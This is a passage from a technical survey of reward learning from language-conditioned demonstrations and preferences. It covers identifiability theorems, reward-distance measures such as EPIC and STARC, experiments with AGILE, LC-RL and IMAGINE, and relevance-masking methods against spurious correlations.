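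Adding an instruction is less straightforward. "Pick up the left one" does not help if the red object is still always on the left, because picking it up satisfies both instructions. "Push the red one" could help if its recordings show red objects on both sides. Those recordings establish that "red" refers to colour in pushing, but strictly they contain no information about the reward for picking up. The conclusion applies to picking up only if "red" means the same thing in both instructions. A network trained on both may treat the word the same way in each, whereas two separate reward models could not transfer what one learned about "red" to the other.

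### Several environments

Moving the objects is a simple case of a general method: watching the same agent pursue the same goal in different environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to a square x. The path sometimes passes through a square y, and an observer can't tell whether y is also rewarding or just on the way. Adding walls to the maze can resolve this. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, y must have its own reward, and the distances give a rough estimate of its size compared with the reward at x.

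Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transitions between d states needs only about log(d/ε) environments to find the reward to within ε, apart from its scale and an added constant. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and worst. At each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches, which gives the state's reward, and can test many states in one environment. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the experimenter sees its whole policy. It also assumes that the reward isn't constant, since any behavior would then be optimal.

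Few experimenters can rearrange the world so freely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments can be enough for a different kind of agent, one that seeks reward but also keeps its choices somewhat random. In a single environment, any function v of the state gives a reward that explains the agent's policy π:

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

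where α sets how random the choices are and T gives the probability of each next state. The function v is the value the agent places on being in each state, and the policy alone leaves it completely open. An agent may walk down a hallway because it likes the hallway or because it likes what is at the end.

A second environment with different transitions, or a second discount factor, gives another formula for the same reward. Setting the two formulas equal produces one equation for each state and action, with two unknown values for each state. With five states and three actions, there are 15 equations and 10 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues assume that α is known, that the observer knows both policies and the transition probabilities, and that the two agents have exactly the same reward. They also note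 that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to several agents and gives a weaker condition that is sufficient for good behaviour in unknown environments.

A second instruction does not count as a second environment in these theorems. An agent told to go to the plate has a different reward from one told to go to the cup, so a second instruction adds unknowns as well as equations. Unless some assumption links the instructions, each one needs its own varied set of environments.

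A reward that fits its training environment perfectly can still fail in another environment with the same states. Skalse and colleagues show this for rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action. Suppose that stepping forward on a slippery floor leads to either of two cells with equal probability. Demonstrations can determine only the average reward of the two outcomes, so rewards of 0 and 1 fit as well as rewards of 10 and −9. On a dry floor, where the robot always reaches the second cell, the first pair gives a reward of 1 and the second gives −9. This particular problem disappears if the reward cannot depend on the outcome.

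### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Where the true reward is known, a good comparison should ignore the harmless differences and register the harmful ones. EPIC, the distance of Gleave and colleagues, does this in three steps, which one can apply to each instruction separately. It begins by replacing each reward with a standard version that contains no trace of shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

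The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. If R contains −Φ(s), the term −R(s, A, S′) adds Φ(s) back, and γR(s′, A, S′) likewise cancels γΦ(s′). The last term removes any added constant. Taking the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions then removes differences of scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

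If the reward depends only on the state reached, the standard version is just the reward minus its average. In the example of the red and blue objects, the distance between "red" and "left" is 0 on the two training cases, 0.71 on all four cases weighted equally, and 1 on the two swapped cases. The answer depends entirely on the choice of cases. Gleave and colleagues make this dependence explicit in their limit on regret:

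regret ≤ 16K ‖R‖₂ · d_EPIC / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward and K is a number large enough that K times the probability of each transition in the comparison is at least its probability under either policy. If swapped scenes make up one case in 200, the distance is only 0.07. But for a policy that meets nothing else, K is at least 200, and without any swapped scenes there is no limit at all.

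Drawing the states independently can also produce impossible transitions, such as a jump from cell 1 to cell 5 in the corridor. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where the reward's values are inaccurate. *STARC* uses the environment's real transitions. Its standard version subtracts the value of the current state under a fixed policy from each reward, adds the discounted value of the next state, and averages over the possible next states. It then divides each resulting reward function by its size and measures the distance between the two.

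A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and it gives upper and lower limits on the worst relative regret. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments, its correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates of the distance can still be far off in larger problems. In a simulated arm-reaching task, the method estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards instead of 0, although it still gave less similar rewards larger distances. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between reward models trained with different techniques or data. A large cluster of similar models is more likely to be correct, because several methods produced much the same reward. However, models all trained on scenes with the red object on the left could agree and still be wrong.

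### Low average error and high regret

Most evaluations of reward models report average error or accuracy on test data similar to the training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error guarantees low regret. They measure error as the average gap between the learned and true rewards, divided by the range of the true reward. They measure regret as a policy's shortfall from the best possible return, divided by the difference between the best and worst possible returns.

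The positive result requires the data to give every state-action pair some probability. A sufficiently small average error then guarantees low regret, because a large error on any pair would raise the average. How small the average must be depends on the rarest pair. If a pair makes up one part in a million of the data, the model can be completely wrong about it and add only one millionth to the average error.

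A learned reward can have low average error on the data and still make a bad policy optimal. For any error level ε, a reward with average error below ε can do this if some high-regret policy visits only states and actions whose total probability in the data is below ε. One such reward matches the true reward everywhere except on those states and actions, where it always equals the true reward's highest value. The bad policy then collects the maximum at every step, so no policy scores higher under the learned reward. The changes affect less than ε of the data, and none is larger than the true reward's full range, so the average error stays below ε.

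The "left" reward is an example. If one training recording in 200 shows a swapped scene, the reward's average error is 0.5%. In a home where the red object is always on the right, an agent trained on this reward picks up the wrong object every time. The theorem establishes that such a reward exists, but experiments with trained policies are needed to show whether ordinary training finds one. Fluri and colleagues also prove that similar failures can still occur when training penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy, as is common for language models.

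For a conditioned reward model, the error is also averaged over instructions. A model can be wrong about everything under an instruction that makes up 1% of the data and still have an average error of at most 1%. A held-out instruction has zero probability in the training data, so the positive result does not cover it, and even zero error on the training instructions guarantees nothing about it.

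### What a shared network assumes

If the rewards for different instructions were unrelated, training on three instructions would not constrain the reward for a fourth. A network shared across instructions still produces a score for the fourth, and that score reflects an assumption about how the words in an instruction combine. Suppose that in some state a model gives 0.5 under "go to the cup", 0.2 under "push the cup" and 0.8 under "go to the plate". If the reward is the sum of a verb term and a noun term, the score for "push the plate" must be 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the reward is the product of a verb factor and a noun factor, the score must be 0.2 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.32. Both rules fit the three training instructions exactly, so those scores cannot determine which rule is right.

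The designs described earlier make this assumption in different ways. A network assembled from one module per word builds it in by using the same module for "red" wherever the word occurs. A network that takes a vector from a pretrained language model relies on instructions with similar vectors getting similar rewards. This works well for "cup" and "mug" but can go wrong for "left" and "right", which occur in similar sentences and may have similar vectors although they call for opposite behaviour.

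More varied training can make a network more likely to learn a regular rule. If "red" appears with many verbs, objects and positions, a network can fit the data with one rule by treating it as a colour everywhere, but it needs exceptions if it treats "red" as a position in some instructions. This variety favours the regular rule only if the training procedure tends to find simpler or smoother solutions. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues point out that if the states an agent can reach in use are very different from those in training, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its tendency to choose one solution that fits the data over another.

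Language is also less regular than the assumption requires. "Open the door" and "open the tin" use the same verb for different results, and a red onion is purple. A reward model that has learned "red" from blocks and cups may score "pick up the red onion" wrongly because it applies the rule consistently. Success on held-out combinations of colours and shapes is therefore evidence that the assumption holds for colours and shapes, but weaker evidence that it holds for instructions whose words combine in other ways.

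## Simulated worlds where the true reward is known

In a simulated world, a researcher can write the true reward as a program and compare it with the learned reward in any state, under any instruction. Most such experiments date from 2018 to 2020. They used small networks that learned every word from scratch and handled a few dozen words at most, so their scores are outdated as a measure of what reward models can do. The experiments are still useful because they allow checks that are rarely possible with a real robot.

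### Moving blocks on a grid

Bahdanau and colleagues built a world called GridLU, a five-by-five grid with blocks in three shapes and three colours. An agent walks around the grid, picks blocks up and puts them down. An instruction either asks for one block next to another, as in "put a red circle above a blue square", or sends the agent to a position next to a block. In the programmed reward, "above" means the cell immediately above. This choice was arbitrary, and the reward model had to infer it from examples.

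The training method, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), repeats three steps:

1. The policy attempts an instruction, and the program stores the states it visits.
2. The reward model trains on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The positives are correct final states from a fixed dataset, each with its instruction. The negatives are the policy's stored states, each with the instruction the policy was attempting.
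3. The policy trains on the learned reward, which is 1 in any state where the reward model's probability of success is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The labels in the second step become less accurate as the policy improves. Suppose the correct examples for "put a red circle above a blue square" are spread evenly over the 20 places where the pair fits on the grid. A successful policy might always build the pair in the same place, and half of its stored states might show it there. If we ignore everything else in the picture, that place accounts for 5% of the positives and 50% of the negatives. The classifier with the lowest loss then gives it a probability of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09, and the policy stops getting reward for a correct result.

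AGILE therefore ranks the stored states by the reward model's output and discards the highest-scoring ones as probable successes. The best setting kept only the lowest-scoring 25% as negatives. With larger shares, training started faster, but performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. The filter also discards incorrect states that score highly. If the reward model wrongly gives a high score to a blue circle above a red square, the filter removes the example that would correct it.

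With this setting, the learned reward agreed with the programmed reward in up to 99.5% of cases during training. A policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 99.5% of its attempts, so the model cannot have reached that accuracy by never giving any reward, which would also score 99.5% if only one state in 200 satisfied its instruction. The best policy trained on the programmed reward succeeded in 99.9% of attempts. Success was 97.5% when an LSTM that read the instruction as a plain sequence replaced the network assembled from one module per word.

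The reward was much less accurate early on, when 20 to 50% of the rewards were false positives, depending on the filter. Yet the AGILE policy learned faster than a policy trained with the same algorithm on the true reward alone. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these mistakes made the task easier at first, because the policy got some reward before it could finish anything. How fast a policy learns is therefore a poor indicator of how accurate its reward is.

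In a separate experiment, Bahdanau and colleagues kept 10% of the grammar's 990 instructions out of training, and the agent performed as well on these as on the rest. They conclude that AGILE had learned a general interpretation of the instructions. There are two reasons for caution. First, the agent acts through its policy network, which can generalise to a new instruction by itself, so the agent's success is only indirect evidence about the reward model. Second, many instructions have an equivalent with the relation reversed, such as "the agent is east of the square" and "the square is west of the agent". If the held-out instructions were a random sample, about 90% of them had an equivalent in training. The goal was then usually familiar, although the network still had to combine its modules in a new arrangement.

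Learning this small language took a lot of data. The agent reached 60% success with 8,000 correct examples, or about eight per instruction, and needed about 130,000 for its best performance.

### Red squares that cannot move

A reward model that has learned what an instruction means should remain correct when the physics changes. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this by making all red squares immovable after training. Most instructions could still be carried out, since an agent can put a circle above a red square without moving the square. The policy's success on instructions that involve a red square fell from 98% to 52%. They then trained the policy further on scores from the frozen reward model, which raised success to 69.3%.

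The improvement shows that the frozen reward still gave useful guidance when the old behaviour no longer worked, but it doesn't explain why success stayed almost 29 points below its original level. The reward model may have made mistakes in situations that the old policy rarely reached, or the policy may have had trouble relearning. Retraining a second policy on the true reward would help separate these explanations. The result also applies only to new physics, because the test didn't change the language or the look of the objects.

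For a second task, Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately did not write a reward program. The agent had to arrange four blocks into one of nine patterns, such as a line, a circle or a "snake", sometimes in a named colour. The 36 instructions have about 390 million correct final states, and the reward model trained on 100,000 of them. The researchers ran the training ten times, chose the policy with the highest learned reward, and judged 200 of its final arrangements by eye.

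They counted 58% as correct. The agent succeeded in 92% of attempts when the grid held only the four blocks it needed, but in 24% when there were four more blocks of another colour. In the failed attempts, it usually moved towards the right pattern until the extra blocks got in its way. This suggests that the policy mostly had trouble moving the blocks. But judging the final arrangements measures the policy and the reward model together. To test the reward model alone, people would have to label correct and incorrect arrangements and compare those labels with its scores.

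### Commands in simulated houses

Fu and colleagues applied their method, LC-RL (language-conditioned reward learning), in a more realistic setting with 76 simulated houses and 14 kinds of object. Each of the 1,413 tasks was either navigation ("go to X") or pick-and-place ("move X to Y"). A program generated ten demonstrations for each task from the best policy under the true reward.

LC-RL is a form of the maximum-entropy method described earlier. At each training step, the algorithm selects a task and computes the best policy for the current learned reward exactly, using a complete map of the house. It then compares how often the demonstrations and this policy take each action a in each state s, and changes the reward network's weights θ in the direction

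Σ (ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_policy(s, a)) ∇θ r(s, a, g),

where the sum runs over all states and actions, and each ρ is a frequency of visits. The update is zero once the frequencies match. The finished reward model needs only the camera view, the action and the command, so it can score behaviour in a house that nobody has mapped.

The main test again computed the exact best policy, now for the finished reward, and counted how often that policy completed the true task. The table gives success rates for both task types combined. "New tasks" combine familiar objects and places in new ways inside the training houses, and "new houses" have layouts absent from training.

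| Method | Training tasks | New tasks | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the optimal policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| Adversarial training with exact planning | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| LC-RL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Network trained directly on the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

LC-RL kept more than half of its training success in new houses, while the copied policy kept about a fifth. This supports the argument that learning a command's goal transfers better than learning the actions that achieve it. But part of LC-RL's advantage comes from planning, because its policy was given an exact plan for each new house during evaluation, whereas the copied policy had to find its way through an unfamiliar one.

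Adversarial training with exact planning matched LC-RL on the training tasks but scored 8 points lower in new houses. Its reward comes from a classifier that distinguishes demonstrations from the policy's behaviour. Fu and colleagues argue that such a classifier need not match the true reward, even when the resulting policy is good. This is a practical example of the ambiguity discussed in the previous section.

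In the last row of the table, the same kind of network had the true reward as its training target and still failed on 14% of the training tasks and about a third of the tasks in new houses. Better demonstrations would not remove those failures. Some of them occur because the commands are ambiguous. For example, a house may contain two beds, and "move the cup to the bed" doesn't identify one. Learning from ten demonstrations per task instead of from the reward itself lowered success in new houses further, from 65.7% to 36.4%.

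Two simplifications make the tasks in the houses easier. The network receives images in which every pixel is already labelled as one of 61 classes, so it has to connect the word "cup" to the cup label but doesn't have to recognise a cup. Each pick-and-place task also has only one object that the agent can pick up, so a reward for putting down any object in the living room would produce the right behaviour for "move pan to living room". The pick-and-place results therefore test whether the network understands the destination in the command more than whether it understands the object. This may be why LC-RL did better on new pick-and-place tasks (56.7%) than on new navigation tasks (47.8%), even though pick-and-place tasks take more steps.

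### When an ordinary learner uses the reward

Exact planning needs a full map, which an agent in a new building wouldn't have. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained policies on the learned rewards with DQN, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm. LC-RL's success rate fell to about 8% on all three sets of tasks.

This collapse is weak evidence about whether the reward was right, because the network trained directly on the true reward did no better with DQN, at 7.5% on training tasks and 9.2% in new houses. An agent that moves at random almost never completes one of these tasks, so it rarely receives the large reward at the end, however accurate that reward is.

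To get around this problem, Fu and colleagues added potential shaping to both rewards, with Φ set to the value of each state under the best policy. This makes exploration easier by leading the agent towards the goal. The network trained on the true reward still did much better in new houses, reaching 57.5% compared with 14.9% for LC-RL.

Fu and colleagues attribute it to noise in the LC-RL reward. For example, suppose the goal gives a reward of 10 and is 20 steps away, while a nearby patch of floor wrongly gives 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 8.2 and 30 steps on the patch are worth about 2.6. An exact planner compares the two and goes to the goal. A learner that has never reached the goal has received reward only from the patch, so it learns to stay there. A test based on exact planning can miss this kind of error.

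### What reward maps reveal

When a world is small enough, a researcher can plot the reward everywhere in it. Fu and colleagues drew floor plans of their simulated houses, with high rewards in blue and low rewards in red. Tasks that involve moving an object need two maps, because the reward depends on whether the agent has picked the object up. For the task of taking a fruit bowl to the bathroom, they also plotted the value of each position, which is the discounted reward an agent can collect from there. The values increase towards the bowl before the pickup and towards the bathroom afterwards.

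The value maps look more convincing than the reward maps, partly because a single rewarded square produces a smooth slope of value across the house, with each step away from it lowering the value slightly. LC-RL and adversarial training both produced reward maps with high reward in scattered places unrelated to the command.

Besides confusing objects or places, the learned reward functions often rewarded the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down. The demonstrations do little to prevent this error, because a demonstrator who carries the bowl into the bathroom nearly always puts it down there. Fu and colleagues connect the error to lower success on pick-and-place tasks. For LC-RL, however, success on these tasks was only 6 to 7 points lower on training tasks and in new houses, and it was higher on new tasks in familiar houses.

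Recent papers still use maps of this kind. *Subgoals as Compass* (2026) plots a learned reward against the angle of a pole balanced on a cart, and the reward rises steadily as the pole approaches upright. This is good evidence that the reward has the right shape for that goal. It doesn't show that the reward would change if the instruction were to lay the pole flat. Testing that would require a second map of the same angles, made with the new instruction.

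A reward model can match the true reward even when it uses the wrong rule. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives an example, although its reward model takes no instruction. An agent moves on a grid with one goal block, in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and gets a reward of 1 for covering the block. A network trained on the true reward reproduced it closely. But when the researchers measured which pixels affected the output, the network depended almost entirely on the picture after the move. The true rule also requires the picture before the move, which shows where the goal was.

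They guessed that the network's reward depended on whether a goal block was visible. An agent that covers the only block hides it, so in every training scene the block was hidden exactly when the agent was on it. To test this, they made scenes by hand. When they removed the block, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block and the agent reached one of the two, the reward was close to 0. With many blocks, it was strongly negative.

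A policy trained on this reward still did well in a world with two goal blocks, because covering one left fewer blocks visible, which raised the reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that the policy would fail badly in a world with an object that deletes the goal blocks, since the agent would be rewarded for going to that object. In the video game Seaquest, they found that the reward network used a simpler shortcut, relying on the score displayed on the screen. Its output became much noisier when they removed the score.

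Knowing the true reward is most useful in tests like these, because the researcher can invent a scene that would never occur in training and still know the correct reward. But someone has to think of the right scene, and Michaud and colleagues got the idea for theirs from their pixel measurements.

### Five kinds of new instruction

An average over held-out instructions can combine easy cases with impossible ones. Colas and colleagues separated the two in their study of IMAGINE, an agent that acts in a two-dimensional world with 32 types of object, including animals, plants and furniture. It can go to places, grasp objects and make living things grow. The descriptions used to train the reward model left out 64 of the 256 possible goals.

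| What is new | Example | Held-out goals | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and object together | grasp red tree | 4 | Good |
| The word "flower" | grasp red flower | 8 | Poor |
| "Grasp" with the category "animal" | grasp any animal | 4 | Good |
| "Grasp" with the object "fly" | grasp blue fly | 4 | Good |
| "Grow" with plants | grow any cactus | 44 | Good |

The ratings follow the researchers' own description of their results. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's rewards that are correct with the share of true successes that it rewards. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. The average F1 was 0.98 on training goals and 0.64 on held-out goals, where scores varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 0.22).

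An average of 0.64 seems low when four of the five kinds are "good". In *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) trained a related reward model on grasping goals only, and it scored 0.94 on 11 held-out goals of the first, third and fourth kinds. If the original model did equally well on all 12 of its goals of those kinds, it must have averaged about 0.57 on the other 52. Since 44 of these are about growing plants, its score on plant-growing goals was probably moderate at best. Colas and colleagues warn that they computed the scores on another policy's recordings, which may differ from the data the reward model receives while its own policy is learning.

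The network failed on "flower" because the LSTM had learned nothing about the word. Flowers could appear in the training scenes, but the word never appeared in a description. The unfamiliar word also disturbed the encoding of the rest of the sentence. Nothing in the training taught the network to infer, as a person might, that the one object with no known name must be the flower. Pretrained encoders have made this failure less important than it was in 2020.

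Growing plants is the most informative case. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, while plants need only water. The training descriptions covered only animals, for which bringing either supply coincided with growth, so a reward model could have learned to reward the delivery instead of the growth. When the agent first practised on plants, it brought food and water equally often, as it had for animals. The reward model gave a positive reward only for water, and the policy gradually changed to match. The reward model had tracked growth, the result that "grow" describes, even though plants required a different action.

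The design of the network made this easier. Its input lists each object's type, colour and size, and how much each has changed since the start of the attempt, so the network receives growth directly as a number. The network also scores each object separately, which lets it apply what it learns about one object to the others. When Colas and colleagues used a network that took in the whole scene at once, F1 fell to 0.60 on training goals and 0.22 on held-out goals. Much of the generalisation therefore depended on the researchers' built-in assumption that every object follows the same rules.

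Karch and colleagues extended the design to pairs of objects, for goals such as "grasp any right of dog thing", which means grasping any object that started to the right of a dog. F1 was 0.92 on training goals of this type and 0.97 on held-out ones. The held-out score comes from only two goals, so it is weak evidence of performance on spatial relations in general.

### Goals given as numbers

When the instruction is a vector, such as the coordinates of a target, the model has no language to learn, and the only question is whether the reward changes correctly with the goal. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) train one network to infer the vector, m, from a single demonstration and a second network to compute the reward r(s, a, m). The training demonstrations cover many related tasks and are not labeled by task.

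They point out that ordinary training could simply ignore m. To prevent this, they add a term that rewards the system when the inference network can recover m from the behaviour that the learned reward produces:

L_info = E[log q(m | τ)],

where q is the inference network's estimate and τ is a trajectory generated for m. If the reward were the same for every m, the trajectories would look alike and q could do no better than guess. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) uses the same term for large populations of interacting agents, and for the same reason. The term makes m matter, but the match with the demonstrations has to ensure that it matters in the right way.

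When goals are numbers, comparing the learned and true rewards separately for each goal is better than relying on an average, which can hide a model's failure to use the goal. For example, an agent might stand at any position s from 1 to 5, with true reward −(s − g)² for a goal g in the same range. A model that ignores g might compute −(s − 3)² instead. Its correlation with the true reward over the five positions is 1 when the goal is 3, about 0.51 when the goal is 2 or 4, and about 0.28 when it is 1 or 5. The average is 0.52, which could be mistaken for the result of a noisy but working model. Plotting the learned reward for each goal would reveal the problem, because all five curves would be identical, with a peak at 3.

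### Beyond a small grammar

AGILE, LC-RL and IMAGINE all drew their test commands from the grammar that generated the training commands. GridLU has 12 meaningful words, and the houses have two sentence patterns. Every word in the held-out commands except "flower" had appeared in training, and every type of object in the tests had appeared in the training scenes. Within these limits, the learned rewards followed new combinations of words, sometimes very accurately. The results can't be extended to ordinary language, where people use unfamiliar words, leave things out and describe the same goal in many ways.

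*Video-Language Critic* (2024) went a little further by testing a reward model on new simulated robot tasks instead of new combinations from a grammar. It trained the model on videos of 40 other tasks. On six held-out tasks, adding the learned reward to a sparse reward raised the policies' average success by 34 percentage points over the sparse reward alone. This tests only whether the learned reward is useful, since it can help a policy explore without matching the true reward in every state.

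Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, tested the earlier methods on instructions written by people. Their agents followed route descriptions, averaging 29 words, through scans of real buildings and succeeded if they stopped within three metres of the goal. In familiar buildings, AGILE succeeded 23.1% of the time, LC-RL 35.9%, and a policy that copied the demonstrations 44.5%. In new buildings, the figures were 25.3%, 21.6% and 30.0%, respectively. Copying beat LC-RL in both cases, although it had been far behind in the simulated houses. Some of LC-RL's poor performance may come from how it was trained, because exact planning was impractical in these buildings and Zhou and Small had to use an ordinary learning algorithm instead.

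Their own method, which uses a second network to write extra instructions for recorded routes, reached a success rate of 53.0% in familiar buildings and 35.7% in new ones. In one version, the extra instructions appeared only in positive examples. The reward model learned to recognise them and gave them high scores whatever the agent did, and success fell from 44.9% to 42.7%. When the extra instructions appeared in both positive and negative examples, success rose to 50.4%.

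## Misleading correlations in the training data

The floor-colour model in the corridor relied on a feature that was not in its instruction. Two research groups have tested whether trained reward models do the same, one with a robot that hands over a mug and the other with coloured cubes. Both groups also tried to discourage this by changing the training so that language marks which features matter.

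### Handing over a mug

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues have a robot arm carry a coffee mug over a table with a laptop on it and a person standing nearby. The state consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its rotation, three for the person's position, three for the laptop's position and one for the table's height. The simulated users can care about how upright the mug is and about its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. For each of these five features, a user can want more, want less or be indifferent, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding indifference to all five.

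A robot arm that swings wide of the laptop may also move closer to the person. A network trained on few demonstrations can then learn to reward closeness to the person instead of distance from the laptop, even if the instruction mentions only the laptop.

To prevent this, the researchers give a language model, GPT-4o, the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers. It returns a relevance mask, with a 1 for each number that matters and a 0 for each that doesn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop and marks the other 13 numbers as irrelevant. Training then adds a penalty, multiplied by a constant λ, to the maximum-entropy loss:

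L_mask = E Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾, g) − r(s, g)|,

where mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to number j alone.

Suppose the demonstrators who avoided the laptop also happened to keep the mug upright, so the learned reward includes the term 0.5u, where u is the rotation number that measures uprightness. Adding 0.4 to u changes the reward by 0.2. The mask's entry for u is 0, so this term of the loss is (1 − 0) × 0.2 = 0.2. With λ = 10, the value used in simulation, it adds 2 to the total loss. The same change to the laptop's position adds nothing to the loss, because the mask's entry for that position is 1, which makes the factor 1 − 1 = 0.

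The random amount averages 0.5, so a reward that gives an irrelevant number the weight w incurs an average penalty of |w|/2 per state. Training removes the weight unless it improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than the penalty. The mask is therefore a soft constraint. The researchers compared it with a hard one, which sets the irrelevant numbers to zero before the network receives them.

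They also trained the same network without a mask, as a version of Fu and colleagues' LC-RL. In simulation, the masked model matched or beat LC-RL in pairwise accuracy, whether users cared about one feature or all five. LC-RL needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach comparable accuracy. But all the models received some further training on the test preferences before this comparison, so it measures how quickly a model learns a new preference, not whether it can score a held-out instruction.

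The test on a real arm did use held-out preferences. Two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers then used each learned reward to choose among the test trajectories and measured the regret. Compared with LC-RL, regret was 59.4% lower with perfect masks and 44.8% lower with masks written by GPT-4o, or about three quarters of the improvement from perfect masks.

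### Invariance as a test and as a loss

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also added random noise to the irrelevant numbers in the real-robot data and measured how much the reward varied. It varied much less for the masked models than for LC-RL. This is weaker evidence than the lower regret, because the masking loss trains the network to do almost exactly what this test measures. The variance also depends on the scale of the reward. Halving every reward cuts the variance to a quarter without changing any ranking. A reward that is the same everywhere has zero variance, so a test of invariance is informative only alongside a test of accuracy.

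Researchers apply the same idea to reward models for text, where the irrelevant features include formatting, length and tone. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer in a pair to neutralise these features while keeping its content, then measures how much the score difference between the two answers changes. If the preferred answer led by 2 points before the rewrite and by 0.5 after it, the change is 1.5. If it then scores below the other answer, the model's preference depended on these features.

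*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains the reward model to ignore irrelevant features by labelling pairs that differ only in those features as ties. The Bradley-Terry loss for a tie is −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), where d is the score difference, and it is lowest at d = 0. The paper also takes two answers to one question, places them under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful there, so the loss penalizes a model that still prefers the longer or better-written one. Unlike the robot's mask, these methods need no list of named numbers, but they depend on a rewrite that leaves the content unchanged.

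### "Stay away"

A mask is hard to write when the instruction doesn't name the object. Suppose some users say "Stay away" and mean the laptop, while others mean the table or the person. A conditioned reward model has only one reward function for that sentence, so it can at best learn a compromise between these meanings, however many demonstrations it has.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use the demonstration to fill in the missing word. They give another language model, GPT-5, the command, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration passes farther from the laptop than the shortest path does, GPT-5 can rewrite the command as "Stay away from the laptop". It can return two commands if both fit. The researchers tested six preferences, each with commands that left out the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's answers included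 the right command 76.4% of the time.

They then compared the resulting masks. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask marks.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Clarification made the masks more selective, but they also left out a few relevant numbers. On new preferences, the masked model with clarified commands had a 21.4% higher pairwise accuracy than LC-RL with ambiguous ones. Part of this gain came from the clearer commands rather than the masks, since the masked model also received them during the test, and LC-RL improved when it got them. The researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which a user without the right answers could not identify.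 The method also needs a demonstration, so it can't help a robot that is given only the command "Stay away".

### Giving a reason for a preference

A person who compares two trajectories can also explain the choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues use such explanations in a method called ReCouPLe. As described earlier, their reward is the inner product of a trajectory vector φ(τ) and an instruction vector ψ(g). A frozen encoder also turns the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector e. ReCouPLe splits the trajectory vector into a part that points along e and a remainder at right angles to it:

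φ∥ = (φᵀe / ‖e‖²) e, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ᵀψ(g) and r⊥ = φ⊥ᵀψ(g). Suppose e is (1, 0), the instruction vector is (0.8, 0.6), the preferred trajectory has the vector (0.9, 0.5) and the other has (0.7, 0.1). Their total rewards are 1.02 and 0.62, a difference of 0.40. Of this, 0.16 lies along the reason and 0.24 comes from something else, possibly colour. Ordinary preference training uses the whole difference to explain the choice, while ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the 0.16 alone. Its strict version adds a penalty for the rest, here 0.24² ≈ 0.06. A more lenient version only encourages the difference along the reason to be larger than the rest. Another term keeps r∥ from making up the whole reward.

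The split alone doesn't keep colour out of r∥. The network learns φ, so if every large cube in training were red, it could store redness along the direction for "larger" and still satisfy every loss. The experiments make this harder by using two tasks that share the same reason but have opposite correlations. The larger cube is always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task.

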